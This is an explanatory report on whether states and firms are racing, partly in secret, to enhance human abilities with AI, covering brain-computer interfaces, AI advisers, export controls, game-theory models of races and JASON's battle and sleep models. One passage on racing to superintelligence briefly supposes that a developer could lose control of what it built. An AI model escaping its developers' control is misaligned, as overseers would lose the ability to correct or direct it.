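# Racing Rivals in Secret to Enhance Human Abilities with AI

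## What is human-enhancing AI, and why would rivals race for it?

Human-enhancing AI is AI that people use to improve their own abilities. It may serve as an adviser or tool, or help scientists find drugs and genetic changes that improve the body or mind. It may also decode brain signals in a brain-computer interface (BCI), a device that links the brain to a computer by reading signals from the brain or sending signals to it. A state whose analysts, pilots or scientists benefit from such AI could outdo an opponent whose people do not, and a firm could outdo its competitors in the same way. Strategists therefore discuss a possible technology race over it, a contest in which being first to a capability, or ahead in it, brings a reward that rivals lose. Much of the work would happen in laboratories and offices, so part of the race could be hidden.

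Human enhancement is much older than AI. The term usually means any use of technology to raise human performance beyond its normal limit, and defence writers often call it "augmentation". *Augmentation Nation* (Davis, Dajee and Bhayana, 2025), a policy brief from Harvard's Belfer Center, distinguishes optimisation from enhancement. Optimisation improves performance "up to the limit of biological potential", while enhancement goes past that limit and can add abilities that humans do not have. The wording comes from the UK Ministry of Defence's *Human Augmentation* (2021), a joint study with Germany's defence planners, which uses eyesight as an example. Glasses, contact lenses and, in most cases, laser surgery are optimisation, because they bring sight up to what a person's biology allows. Binoculars and night-vision goggles are enhancement, and so would be a gene edit for sharper eyes. The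 distinction depends only on the result, so laser surgery usually counts as optimisation even though it is permanent and more advanced than binoculars.

In *The future of human enhancement in the military domain*, Klerx (2025) instead defined enhancement as anything that raises performance beyond what restoring or sustaining health requires. A drug that brings a healthy but average recruit up to the best that recruit's body can do is enhancement for Klerx and optimisation for Davis and colleagues. The difference hardly matters to an opponent, who faces the same performance either way. An army that got its soldiers' sleep and nutrition right might gain more than one that gave implants to tired soldiers. The UK Ministry of Defence expected large gains from these basics at relatively low cost.

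### Three routes from AI to ability

An intelligence analyst with ten thousand intercepted messages and one day to report on them can use an AI adviser to summarise the messages, flag contradictions between them and propose explanations the analyst had not thought of. The analyst decides which explanations to believe. Although the analyst's body is unchanged, Davis and colleagues list AI decision-support systems as cognitive augmentation, alongside stimulants and neural implants, and Klerx includes AI whether it is inside or outside the body. Including it makes practical sense because no unaided person can read everything that now reaches a headquarters, and an analyst who can get through it with help has passed a human limit. AI advice also needs no surgery or clinical trial, so it is the quickest form of enhancement to spread through an organisation.

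An experiment at the University of California, Los Angeles, is a clear example of the BCI route. UCLA Samueli's *AI Co-Pilot Boosts Noninvasive Brain-Computer Interface by Interpreting User Intent* (2025) describes four participants, one paralysed from the waist down, who wore caps that recorded the brain's electrical activity through the scalp. One algorithm turned the recordings into movements of a cursor or a robotic arm. A second AI system used a camera to infer what the person was trying to do and helped them do it. The paralysed participant moved four blocks with the arm in about six and a half minutes, a task he could not finish without the AI. The other three performed 2.1 times better with the AI on, according to Scimex's *AI could help brain-computer interfaces assist people with paralysis*.

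That 2.1 figure compares the interface with AI to the same interface without it, not to a healthy person using an ordinary mouse. Implanted devices perform far better, but so far they too restore lost abilities rather than enhance healthy people. In *Long-term independent use of an intracortical brain–computer interface* (2026), a paralysed man used an implant at home for more than 3,800 hours and kept a full-time job, communicating at 56 words a minute. That is transformative for him, but still well below the speed of ordinary conversation. For healthy operators, the nearer prospect may be a headset that monitors the wearer. The review *Neurotechnology for enhancing human operation of robotic and semi-autonomous systems* describes how researchers have already used scalp sensors to track the mental state of drone pilots. Software that detects when a pilot is overloaded could hand some of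 the work to someone else.

In biological enhancement, researchers use AI to find a drug or genetic change, and the soldier or scientist who receives it never has to use the AI. Suppose a military laboratory wants a pill that keeps a pilot alert for 48 hours. Its chemists could have a model rank a large library of molecules by likely effect and likely harm, then test the best few. Geneticists could search in the same way for a change that improves night vision. Unlike an AI adviser or a headset, these enhancements don't depend on a network or a battery. But researchers still have to test the drug on people and wait to see whether side effects appear, and faster searching does little to shorten that wait.

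### Enhancing people or replacing them

An enhanced soldier still does the job that an autonomous weapon would take over. Klerx asked why anyone would need a pharmaceutically enhanced soldier when it is possible to send robots.

In 2021, the UK Ministry of Defence concluded that the winners of future wars would be those who best combine people and machines, and that human enhancement binds the two together. It reasoned that machines surpass people in speed, endurance and handling data, but people cope better with the unforeseen. Its example was Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who in 1983 overrode an automated warning of an American missile attack, correctly judging it false. The ministry also wrote that humans remain unrivalled in general intelligence "(for now)". AI has advanced a great deal since then, so that qualification matters more. If machines working alone overtake enhanced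 people at some task, a lead in enhancement at that task is worth little.

In practice, enhancing people and replacing them overlap. In the UCLA experiment, the participant supplied the intention and the AI supplied part of the skill. If the AI improved further, the person's share would shrink towards just choosing a goal. Davis and colleagues imagine a soldier directing a swarm of drones through a BCI. The drones replace a platoon, but they also enhance the soldier. A rough test of whether an AI is still enhancing someone is to remove that person and see whether performance drops. If it doesn't, the person was no longer contributing.

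### The argument for a secret race

In 2002 the US National Science Foundation and Department of Commerce published *Converging Technologies for Improving Human Performance*, a report they had commissioned on combining nanotechnology, biotechnology, information technology and cognitive science. The planned uses included military enhancement. JASON, a group of scientists who advise the US government, studied the military side in 2008. *Human Performance Enhancement* (2018), from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, criticised the US military for failing to exploit methods that already worked, from better sleep to stimulants. The British-German study of 2021, which looked ahead to 2050, warned of a new arms race and said that countries might have to adopt augmentation or lose influence, prosperity and security to those that did. Weeks later the UK's Cyber and Specialist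 Operations Command (2021) told the public that, as in cyber warfare, those who can use the technology have the advantage over those who cannot or will not.

Spelled out, with AI added, the reasoning runs as follows.

1. Enhancement raises performance. For some older methods the evidence is solid; CNAS cites strength gains of roughly 5 to 20 per cent from anabolic steroids. For AI the thing to establish is how much advantage enhancement gives outside the laboratory.
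2. Rivalry rewards relative performance. If both sides' analysts become twice as fast, both have paid and neither has gained on the other. This is truer of a war or a bidding contest than of medicine, where everyone can benefit at once, so the size of the prize for being ahead varies from case to case.
3. An early lead may grow. Enhanced scientists might find the next enhancement sooner, which would make the lead a compounding advantage. At the extreme lies what the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to let its holder dominate all rivals. Does a lead really grow, or do rivals catch up?
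4. Each side therefore has a reason to hurry. Formal models of races can show why the prospect of a lead has this effect, and when it is strong enough to make developers cut corners.
5. Each side also has a reason to hide. A rival that learns of a programme can copy it, speed up its own or try to sabotage it. But a capability that nobody knows about deters nobody, so one has to ask when it pays to hide progress and when to reveal it.

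The argument depends on some of these steps more than others. If enhancement gives little advantage, the steps after the first don't matter. If leads fade, a brief lead is still worth having in case war comes while it lasts, but that is a much weaker reason to take risks. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) make a related point about artificial superintelligence (AI that vastly exceeds people at nearly every cognitive task). They argue that if capability rises gradually, other states can start their own projects and keep rough parity.

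The steps also leave several questions open. Davis and colleagues describe programmes in the United States, China and Russia, but whether these amount to a race, how much of it is hidden, and what happened when states enhanced people in secret before are separate questions. The case for speed and secrecy would weaken if secrecy made the race more dangerous, or if rivals could detect a hidden programme and respond.

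### The race as a game

Game theorists study choices whose results depend on what others choose. In this example, two states, A and B, each choose whether to develop human-enhancing AI for advantage or hold back. Each cell in the table shows A's result, then B's, from 4 (best) to 1 (worst).

| | B holds back | B develops |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| A develops | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

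If B holds back, A gets 4 by developing and 3 by holding back. If B develops, A gets 2 by developing and 1 by holding back. A does better by developing in either case, and the same is true for B. Both therefore develop and get 2 each, although they would have gotten 3 each if both had held back. This is the prisoner's dilemma. Both developing is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither side can do better by changing only its own choice. Both holding back is not an equilibrium, because either side could gain by developing instead.

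*GT-HarmBench* (2026), a set of test scenarios for AI systems, includes one in which a defence minister negotiates with a rival over autonomous weapons. If both sides accepted a verifiable limit, they would stay roughly equal, which is a good result. The minister's best outcome, though, is to accelerate while the rival keeps to the limit. The incentives could be the same if the two sides were negotiating over enhanced soldiers.

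A game can have more than one equilibrium. In an example from *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), two friends prefer different coffee shops but care most about being together, so meeting at either shop is a stable outcome. The theory identifies both outcomes but doesn't predict which one the friends will reach.

Katzke and Futerman think a race to superintelligence is a trust dilemma, in which each state likes mutual restraint best and races only if it expects the other to. Swapping the 3s and 4s in the table gives these preferences, and mutual restraint and mutual development are then both equilibria. They think states would prefer restraint because racing could provoke a war, the winner might lose control of what it built, and even a controlled superintelligence could concentrate enough power to wreck a democracy from within. Those reasons apply poorly to an adviser that makes analysts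 somewhat better at their jobs. For modest enhancement, the prisoner's dilemma seems a more natural starting point. The trust dilemma becomes plausible if the gains are big enough to frighten a rival into attacking, or if the enhanced people are seriously harmed.

How much secrecy matters depends on which game the rivals are playing. A state's progress is private information, which means that the state knows it and its rivals do not. In the one-off prisoner's dilemma above, A develops whatever it believes about B, so hiding does not change that choice. In the trust dilemma, A's best choice depends on how likely it thinks B is to hold back. If A puts that probability at *p*, and the numbers are treated as amounts and not just ranks, holding back is worth 4*p* + 1(1 − *p*) to A on average and developing is worth 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*). Holding back is better only if *p* is above one half. If being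 left behind is much worse, at −5 instead of 1, *p* has to exceed seven eighths.

Two states that would both prefer restraint can still end up racing because neither can see what the other is doing. Davis and colleagues point out that it is hard to monitor how a state enhances its soldiers in laboratories. An AI adviser on an analyst's desk may be even harder for an outsider to detect.

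## Is such a race under way, and how much of it is hidden?

American and Chinese companies are competing openly over brain-computer interfaces, and both governments want their own side to win. It is much less clear that anyone is racing to enhance healthy soldiers and analysts. Militaries have announced some such programmes, but most of the case for a hidden race comes from officials who do not show their evidence and from analysts who infer military work from civilian research.

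### Brain-computer interfaces in 2026

In March 2026 China became the first country to clear an implanted brain-computer interface for commercial sale. The implant is meant to restore hand movement in people with spinal cord injuries, according to Bettelheim's *Brain implants fuel U.S.-China bioscience rivalry* (2026). Chinese regulators approved several other devices during the year. Ruberry (2026), in *China ramps up brain computer interface push*, linked the approvals, and the state subsidies behind them, to China's wish to compete with Neuralink, Elon Musk's implant company. The country's ageing population is another reason. Ruberry put cases of age-related neurological disorders at 468 million in 2021, up 42 per cent since 1990.

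China's medical products regulator has also approved a third technical standard for BCI devices, which takes effect in September 2027. It sets requirements for how developers collect, label and store electrical recordings of the brain for use with AI. ChinaTechNews' *China Is Quietly Building The Ultimate Rulebook For Brain Implants* (2026) describes it as the first standard anywhere to cover the use of AI on such recordings. It could also help military researchers, since an AI that decodes brain signals needs consistent recordings to learn from. But the government is probably not trying to hide the whole field, since it publishes standards for it.

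American companies are just as open about their work. Neuralink put its first implant into a patient in January 2024, and two months later it broadcast him playing chess by moving a cursor with his thoughts. Neuralink and its competitors Synchron, Paradromics and Precision Neuroscience are still testing their devices, which are meant to help with problems such as paralysis and loss of speech.

Some people in Washington think the United States is losing. *Securing U.S. Leadership in Brain-Computer Interfaces* (2026), a staff paper from the National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology, which Congress set up, said China "is emerging as the new global leader". It cited the March approval and a Chinese strategy of July 2025, which made BCIs a "future industry" alongside quantum technology and 6G and set goals for 2030. The United States had no such strategy and no implantable BCI on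 the market. At least six federal bodies funded or regulated the technology without a common plan, and funding for the main government neuroscience programme had fallen by about half in three years. American laboratories were also short of monkeys, for which China has historically been the leading source.

China approved a device first, but the staff also described its plan as a way "to close the gap" in commercialisation, manufacturing and data, which suggests that it trails in those areas. They warned that new neurological treatments have a 5.9 per cent chance of US approval and take 11.1 years on average to get it. Those figures come from a study of drug development, so they may not apply to implants, which are devices. The staff put the regulator's review of a new implant at 12 to 18 months, although the trials before it can take years.

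Their military argument is weaker. They wrote that countries could use BCIs to control swarms of drones "at the speed of thought", citing a 2019 magazine article about American military research and a Red Cross blog post on whether BCIs could comply with the laws of war. This describes what might become possible, not anything China has built. Most of the recommendations are about medicine, such as clearer approval rules, faster trials and Medicare payment for implants. The staff also acknowledged that many implants fail after the first year, which would make them of little use to an army.

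### What the three militaries are doing

DARPA, the Pentagon's agency for advanced research, has announced several programmes to enhance healthy people. It launched Next-Generation Nonsurgical Neurotechnology (N3) in 2018 to develop BCIs that able-bodied service members could use without surgery, for example to control drones. Its 2017 Targeted Neuroplasticity Training programme explored whether stimulating the vagus nerve, which runs from the brainstem to the abdomen, could improve training in marksmanship, target detection and intelligence analysis. *AI-powered military neurotech* (Sternstein, 2026) describes a smaller Air Force project with the start-up Neurable, a $1.2 million study of whether headphones fitted with electrodes can track a service member's mental fitness.

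Little of this has reached the troops. Kamieński (2026), in *All Too Quiet on the Western Neuroenhancement Front*, wrote that brain stimulation has produced promising experiments for decades but no battlefield use. Engineers on a DARPA-funded project built a prototype helmet with ultrasound stimulation as early as 2010, but nobody developed it further. Drugs are the exception, and their use is not secret. Some American aircrews take modafinil to stay awake. The budget does not suggest that the United States is in a desperate race either, since Davis and colleagues put biotechnology at under 4 per cent of DARPA's funding in 2024.

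The sums for AI advisers are larger. In July 2025 the US Defense Department announced contracts worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. A year earlier, Chinese researchers, some from the military's Academy of Military Science, had published a paper on ChatBIT, a chatbot for military questions. They built it from a model that Meta had released for anyone to download. So both militaries have shown publicly that they want such tools. It is harder to find out how much their officers rely on them. Richard Danzig, a former US Navy secretary, thinks this matters more than the technology. He compared a military that cannot absorb AI to someone at a feast with his jaw wired shut. He was one of the senior national security figures interviewed for *AI and International Security* (Pruet, Makanju and colleagues, 2026), an OpenAI paper.

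China's published programmes are mostly civilian. In a June comparison, NSCEB (2026) found BCIs among the priorities of the new five-year plan. Davis and colleagues put the budget of China's large brain-science project at between $0.5 billion and $7 billion, a range too wide to show whether China outspends the United States. On the military side, Kamieński mentioned BCI research at China's National University of Defense Technology and a "military brain project" that aims to turn neuroscience into tools for war, but thought that these had probably not been deployed.

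Tianjin University shows why civilian and military research are hard to separate. Its researchers helped draft the new Chinese standard, and ChinaTechNews credited them with the world's largest collection of BCI patents, which are public documents. Davis and colleagues list the same university among places doing enhancement research under "civil-military fusion", the Chinese policy of putting civilian technology to military use. Both descriptions may be right, because a paper on decoding brain signals looks the same whether the work will be used for a stroke patient or a pilot.

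There is less evidence about Russia. Its armament plan includes the Ratnik-3 combat suit, which has a powered exoskeleton, but sanctions and limited money have slowed the work. Davis and colleagues also mention a reported BCI chip and military research on brain stimulation and stress, but think Russia is unlikely to pioneer breakthroughs. In 2017 President Putin said that genetically engineered soldiers could be worse than a nuclear bomb, which Davis and colleagues read as a sign that he might prefer global rules.

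### Export and investment controls

The US government has already cited human enhancement as a reason to restrict trade. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which licenses sensitive exports, first asked in 2018 whether it should control BCIs. BIS (2021) asked again, this time inviting comments on whether BCIs could give anyone a "qualitative military or intelligence advantage". Two medical companies raised concerns, according to Export Compliance Daily's *Export Controls Could Harm Innovation, Use of Brain-Computer Tech, BIS Hears* (2022). Medtronic feared that controls would stop it from sharing technology with its foreign employees in the United States, and Blackrock Neurotech asked BIS to exempt rehabilitation devices. The controls were still a proposal in 2026, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *$1.7 Million Penalty for Export Violations* (2026).

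BIS's *Controls on Certain Laboratory Equipment and Related Technology To Address Dual Use* (2025) introduced licence requirements for advanced flow cytometers, which measure many features of single cells at once, and for certain mass spectrometers that identify proteins. BIS reasoned that these machines generate large, high-quality sets of biological data, and that a rival could use the data to train AI to help with "human performance enhancement", brain-machine interfaces and possibly biological weapons. AI would be used here to search for biological means of enhancement. Officials wrote that "certain countries" were already pursuing such a strategy, but did not name them. The press release, BIS's *Commerce Implements New Controls to Address National Security Risks Related to Biotechnology* (2025), refers to evidence of this but gives none.

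The bureau has also punished a company for selling to a Chinese military laboratory. In August 2026, BIS (2026) announced a settlement with Plexon, a small neuroscience firm in Dallas. Plexon exported eight systems for recording brain activity between February 2022 and August 2023, according to MLex's *US BIS announces enforcement settlement with Plexon Inc* (2026). The buyer was China's Academy of Military Medical Sciences, which was on the US list of restricted buyers because of suspected work on "brain-control weaponry". Plexon agreed to a $1.7 million penalty, which the bureau suspended on conditions.

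The sale establishes only that a Chinese military institute bought equipment for animal neuroscience. Its researchers could have wanted it for a weapon, an enhancement or a treatment for head injuries. Export Law Blog's *Company Fined $1.7M for Export of Animal Mind-Reading Machine* objects that the equipment only records from neurons in animals, while the bureau's 2021 notice described a BCI as passing information in both directions. Taken literally, that description would also exclude any human implant that only reads signals.

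On 22 October 2026 the US Treasury proposed a broader measure, which would bar Americans from most new private investments in Chinese companies that develop or produce BCIs, according to Inside BCI's *US Treasury proposes barring new US private investment in Chinese brain-computer interface* (2026). Comments are due by 7 December. The proposal covers quantum sensors only if they are intended for military, government intelligence or mass surveillance use. It sets no such limit for BCIs and no technical threshold, so on its face it would cover a start-up that makes headsets for stroke patients. This breadth may show how seriously Treasury takes the threat, or it may mean that Treasury can't tell the dangerous companies from the harmless ones.

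### What AI companies keep to themselves

The gap between what a developer has and what outsiders can use is easier to confirm for AI companies than for armies. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all have stronger models than the ones they sell, and they don't hide this. In July 2025, OpenAI announced that an experimental model had reached gold-medal standard on that year's International Mathematical Olympiad problems, and that it would not release a model with that level of ability for several months. Google DeepMind announced a similar result the same week and planned to let trusted testers, including mathematicians, try its model before subscribers could. Outsiders knew that both models existed but had no way to check what else they could do.

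Computing power widens the gap. Pruet and colleagues point out that many tasks a model fails when it reasons briefly become possible when it reasons for longer, which makes it harder to know what a model is capable of. A company with large data centres can let its model work on a problem for far longer than most customers would pay for, so its staff could get more out of the model than the public does, even after the model is released.

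Employees use these models to write code, analyse experiments and look for mistakes, so they are enhanced workers by this report's definition, with a head start of some months over everyone else. This does not show how much faster they work. They are also unusually well placed to avoid Danzig's problem of the wired jaw, because the people who build a model are the first to learn how to use it.

The race is partly hidden, though oddly, the competitors advertise their secret models. Governments know less than they would like. Pruet and colleagues concluded that security planning would depend on better information from the AI laboratories, much as nuclear deterrence once depended on technical advice from nuclear scientists.

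### Do looser ethics make China and Russia faster?

Davis and colleagues argue that China and Russia can develop enhancements faster because they tolerate experiments that American rules would delay or forbid. The United States could then face what they call "ethical overmatch", in which a rival gains an advantage because it has fewer scruples. If they are right, there would be strong pressure to hurry and to relax the rules.

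Davis and colleagues' sources are weaker than their claim. They cite an April 2019 post on a US Army blog for the statement that Chinese military institutes are reportedly working on gene editing and BCIs for soldiers. Their forecast that China could lead the world in the military use of biological enhancement by 2030 also appears in the post's title. They cite a 2020 editorial in the *Taipei Times*, a newspaper in Taiwan, for the statement that countries such as China are "perceived as unencumbered by ethical concerns". An editorial is reasonable evidence that some people perceive China this way, but not that they are right. Davis and colleagues also draw on two studies by Elsa Kania, a specialist on the Chinese military. These are more substantial, but they are a better guide to what Chinese strategists hope for than to what Chinese laboratories have achieved.

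The best-known example is the birth in 2018 of babies whose genomes a Chinese scientist, He Jiankui, had edited when they were embryos. Davis and colleagues see it as a sign of China's readiness to push the boundaries of biology. But He Jiankui was a university researcher trying to make children resistant to HIV, and his work had no known military purpose. The Chinese government condemned the work, and a court sent him to prison for three years. The case is evidence of poor oversight, but his punishment suggests that he was not doing what the state wanted.

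Davis and colleagues reason about Russia from its past behaviour. They mention the state's doping of athletes and its military's willingness to use stimulants and painkillers, and suggest that Russian commanders in Ukraine might give soldiers risky drugs if they thought it would help. This is a plausible guess, but the source given for it is a 2023 article whose headline is about the Pentagon and brain implants.

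Davis and colleagues do not compare how long the same trial takes in China and in the United States, so even if China's ethics are looser, the effect on speed is unknown. The commission's staff wrote that developers were taking their trials to "Australia and China" because researchers there can start studies more easily and recruit patients faster. Nobody accuses Australia of gaining an advantage through looser ethics. If simpler paperwork and state subsidies account for most of China's speed, the United States could copy both without relaxing its rules on consent.

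### Hype and threat inflation

Some scholars of international relations would find the pattern familiar. In *Hyping emerging military technology* (2023), Ash Rossiter defined hype as excessive expectations about a new technology's near-term impact, and examined how it affects which weapons states pursue. Threat inflation is the related habit of presenting a danger as greater than the evidence supports. *Quantum Technology Hype and National Security* compared the two and found ample hype about quantum computers and sensors, which appeared to have led to consequential decisions.

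Bad forecasts can survive for a long time because few people go back to check them. *New Precision Strike Weapons in the Russo-Ukrainian War*, which examined how Russian missiles and glide bombs performed once Russia used them, argues that predictions about emerging technologies are "rarely held to account". Forecasts about enhancement are especially likely to escape scrutiny, since no battle has shown one side's BCIs failing to work. A project presented at Harvard Kennedy School examines how states' claims about "press-released" weapons may feed a security spiral between rivals.

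Something like that could happen here. Chinese officials subsidise implants to catch up with Neuralink, American officials cite the Chinese implants as a reason to spend more, and each side uses the other's announcements as evidence. Many of the people raising the alarm are also asking for policy changes or funding. The commission's staff, who consulted experts including industry representatives and venture capitalists, want easier approval for BCIs, and Davis and colleagues want more federal investment. That doesn't make them wrong, but it is a reason to check their sources.

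Kamieński is more candid than most. He judged that China's military programmes have probably not reached deployment, but wrote that "this uncertainty and ambiguity itself justifies sustained Western engagement". He has a point, because research takes years and a state that waits for proof may start too late. But his argument is harder to test than most, since evidence of a Chinese programme and a lack of evidence would both be reasons to speed up. It is a good case for modest research and for watching China closely, but not for hurrying devices into service, because the same reasoning would justify almost anything.

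Critics of hype draw their evidence from missiles and quantum technology, which shows that people often exaggerate but not that they are exaggerating now. Much of the BCI work is medical and openly published, but a military can read the same papers and buy the same headsets.

### What public sources can and cannot establish

Device approvals, patents, contracts and court records leave little doubt that China and the United States are both investing in BCIs and that both militaries are interested in AI advisers. Public sources can also show the intentions a government is willing to state, but they are much worse at showing results. DARPA announced its N3 programme publicly, for example, but that doesn't oblige anyone to publish what the programme achieved.

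Public sources are least useful for showing that a secret programme does not exist. Suppose an analyst thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that a rival has a hidden enhancement programme, and an 80 per cent chance that such a programme would leave no public trace. The analyst searches and finds nothing. Before the search, the chance that a programme existed and left no trace was 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.24, and the chance that there was no programme was 0.7. The new estimate is therefore 0.24 ÷ (0.24 + 0.7), or about 26 per cent, which is only slightly below the original 30 per cent.

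Finding no evidence is more informative when a programme is hard to hide. If only one such programme in five could escape notice, finding nothing would lower the estimated chance that one exists from 30 to about 8 per cent. A large programme of brain implants for healthy soldiers might be hard to hide, since it needs surgeons, specialised suppliers and years of medical care. An AI adviser would be easier to hide because it needs only software and computers that an army may already have. The lack of public evidence is therefore a fairly good reason to doubt that any state has thousands of soldiers with brain implants, but it gives little reason to doubt that one has given its analysts a much better AI than it admits to.

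Officials may know more. Outsiders cannot tell whether the "evidence" behind the 2025 export rule is excellent intelligence that the government cannot reveal without exposing its sources, or the same few articles that everyone else cites.

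## How much advantage does enhancement give?

The value of an enhancement depends on the contest as well as on the size of the gain. A sprinter who becomes 2 per cent faster may win a medal, but an army whose soldiers become 2 per cent stronger may notice no difference. JASON, the scientific advisory group, made this point after the Pentagon asked it to judge whether adversaries could exploit human enhancement. Its report, Williams's *Human Performance* (2008), compares a mathematical model of battle with one of Olympic sport. JASON mainly considered drugs, training, sleep and early brain-computer interfaces. AI can sometimes multiply what a person gets done, so the models also need testing with larger gains.

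### A model of battle

JASON started from a model that the British engineer Frederick Lanchester published in 1916. Two forces fight until one is gone. A and B are the numbers of troops on each side, and kA and kB are their effectiveness, meaning how fast each soldier puts opponents out of action. Equipment, training and enhancement all go into k. Each side loses troops at a rate that depends on how many opponents it faces and how good they are:

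dA/dt = −kB·B

dB/dt = −kA·A

If B has 1,000 soldiers and each puts 0.01 opponents out of action per hour, A loses 10 soldiers an hour. As B's numbers fall, A's losses slow.

Under these equations kA·A² and kB·B² shrink at exactly the same rate, 2·kA·kB·A·B, so the difference between them stays the same throughout the battle:

kA·A² − kB·B² = constant

If the constant is positive, A wins, because B reaches zero first. Numbers count as squares and effectiveness does not. An army half the size of its opponent therefore needs soldiers four times as effective just to draw. To find what a victory costs A, set B's final number to zero and solve for the fraction of A's troops lost, where A₀ and B₀ are the starting numbers:

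CA = 1 − √(1 − (kB/kA)·(B₀/A₀)²)

In JASON's example, the two armies are the same size and army A's soldiers are four times as effective. A loses 1 − √(1 − 1/4), or 13.4 per cent, of its troops. If A's advantage drops by 5 per cent, from 4 to 3.8, the loss rises only to about 14.2 per cent, which is eight more casualties in an army of 1,000.

When losses are small, the formula simplifies to roughly half of (kB/kA)·(B₀/A₀)². A 16 per cent gain in effectiveness then cuts casualties by about 16 per cent, as would 8 per cent more troops. Fortification matters far more than either. In this model, the old rule that attackers need three times the defenders' numbers implies that a dug-in soldier is about nine times as effective as an attacker.

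Williams concluded that small changes in effectiveness "can never make decisive changes" for a side that intends to win with acceptable losses. The condition about losses matters when the armies are evenly matched. Under the formula, two identical forces destroy each other, but if A gains a 5 per cent edge in effectiveness, A wins and loses 78 per cent of its troops. So between near equals, a small enhancement can change who wins without making the war worth fighting. Real battles also involve luck and terrain, which could easily outweigh a 5 per cent edge, and armies usually retreat long before they are destroyed. An edge of that size gives a government little reason to attack, though its rival has some reason to worry.

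### Olympic athletes and special forces

People expect more from small gains because they think of sport. In JASON's second model, a country picks its team from the extreme tail of a bell curve. In the long jump, say, the best of 10,000 people is about 3.5 standard deviations above the average, and the best of 100,000 is about 4.1 above it. Since 4.1 is 17 per cent more than 3.5, a drug that increases an athlete's margin over the average by 17 per cent helps as much as choosing from ten times as many people. (JASON used an approximation; exact tables give 3.7 and 4.3, a difference of about 15 per cent.) JASON used this model to explain how East Germany, with the help of drugs, could compete with countries ten times its size.

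The 17 per cent applies to the margin over the average, so the jump itself lengthens by a much smaller percentage. Suppose the average young person jumps 4 metres, with a standard deviation of half a metre. The best of 10,000 young people jumps 5.75 metres. Adding 17 per cent to the margin of 1.75 metres brings the jump to 6.05 metres, an improvement of about 5 per cent. This small improvement matters so much because very few people can jump that far, and because the judges reward only the order of finish.

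Many members of US special forces see themselves as the military's Olympians and expect the same logic to apply to them. Williams called the analogy false. Special forces rarely face another elite team in an even match where the more exceptional side wins. Usually a small unit has to overcome a larger number of ordinary obstacles, such as guards or a mountain, and may suffer casualties at each one. Lanchester's model describes this situation, with a very large kA. If 12 commandos attack 36 guards and are 36 times as effective, they lose 13.4 per cent, as in the first example. A 5 per cent drop in their effectiveness again raises the loss only to 14.2 per cent, so making these already superb soldiers slightly better still changes little.

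The comparison could fail if the same team were only just good enough to win, because a small enhancement might then save the mission. Commanders try not to plan missions with such a narrow margin, but they don't always know the margin in advance.

### What less need for sleep would be worth

JASON did find that one biological change, the ability to cope with less sleep, could matter a great deal. After 72 hours of hard training with almost no sleep, soldiers missed about 35 per cent of their targets, compared with about 3 per cent when rested. Caffeine greatly improved their scores on several computer tests but improved their shooting only slightly, so laboratory scores can overstate an enhancement's practical benefit.

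To estimate what sleep is worth, JASON added it to the battle model. If soldiers sleep for a fraction τ of the day, only 1 − τ of the army is awake at any time. But soldiers who sleep too little fight badly, so JASON multiplied their effectiveness by tanh(τ/τ₀), a curve that rises steeply at first and then levels off. The constant τ₀ is the amount of sleep below which performance drops sharply. Casualties are then proportional to

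1 ÷ [(1 − τ)²·tanh(τ/τ₀)]

With τ₀ at eight hours, casualties are lowest when soldiers sleep 6.2 hours a night. Cutting that to five hours raises casualties by only about 2 per cent, and cutting it to four raises them by 11 per cent. So JASON thought an army could cut its soldiers' sleep somewhat without much harm.

Reducing how much sleep soldiers need has a much larger effect. Williams reported that lowering this need, τ₀, from eight hours to six would cut casualties by 23 per cent, although the formula gives about 17. Soldiers who needed as little sleep as a giraffe, 1.9 hours, would suffer roughly half the casualties, and an opponent would need about 40 per cent more troops to compensate. JASON said such an advantage would be a serious threat but thought it unlikely at the time, partly because nobody knew why people need sleep. An AI-assisted search for a drug that safely reduced the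 need for sleep would therefore be worth more to an army than most other drug projects.

The supplements soldiers were already taking looked much less useful. The United States and four close allies had evaluated 86 of them and found only a few active enough to be interesting. JASON remarked that any college professor could confirm that students' use of drugs such as modafinil had not noticeably raised grades.

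### Which contests reward a small edge?

A long war of attrition is closest to Lanchester's model. Artillery crews who reload 5 per cent faster fire 5 per cent more shells, and the other side can respond with more guns. Most office work in a defence ministry is similar. It helps if an analyst reads a few more reports each day, but a ministry gains nothing extra from reading more than its rivals.

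Codebreaking has a threshold that neither model includes. If an intercepted order is useful for 24 hours and a team needs 30 to read it, the team's work has no value for that operation. A tool that made the team 25 per cent faster would cut the time to 24 hours. The same improvement would matter much less to a team that needed only ten hours. The size of the advantage therefore depends on how fast the team was before the enhancement, which a rival usually doesn't know.

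Markets vary in how much they reward a small advantage. If two traders spot the same mispriced share, the first to buy it gets most of the profit. A sealed bid for a single contract also has one winner. But a supermarket whose staff work 5 per cent faster has slightly lower costs and perhaps slightly more customers, and its competitors stay in business.

In a race to a discovery, the first laboratory to finish gets the patent or the weapon, but how much a small edge helps depends on how much luck is involved. If both laboratories know exactly what to do, the one that works 10 per cent faster will nearly always finish first. If each has a constant daily chance of a breakthrough, and one laboratory's chance is 10 per cent higher, it finishes first only 1.1 ÷ 2.1 of the time, or 52 per cent. Even if enhancement makes its daily chance double its rival's, it finishes first 67 per cent of the time,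 which leaves the rival a one in three chance of winning.

### Trials with professionals

In *AutoAnalysis*, the largest summary of experiments on people working with AI, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) used AI agents to find and combine studies of generative AI. They drew 1,955 comparisons between people with and without AI from 420 peer-reviewed papers. On average, people with AI did better by 0.53 standard deviations, but results differed enormously between experiments, so the average is a poor forecast for any particular job. Humans checked the AI agents' work on only 30 papers at each stage.

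Psychologists usually consider a gain of half a standard deviation moderate, but it is close to the 0.6 standard deviations that separate the best of 10,000 people from the best of 100,000 in JASON's Olympic model. If AI gave top performers the same boost, a country that used it in a winner-takes-all contest would gain almost as much as if its population had grown tenfold. Whether it would is very uncertain, because most participants in these experiments were not among the best in the world, and AI that helps ordinary workers may offer little to experts.

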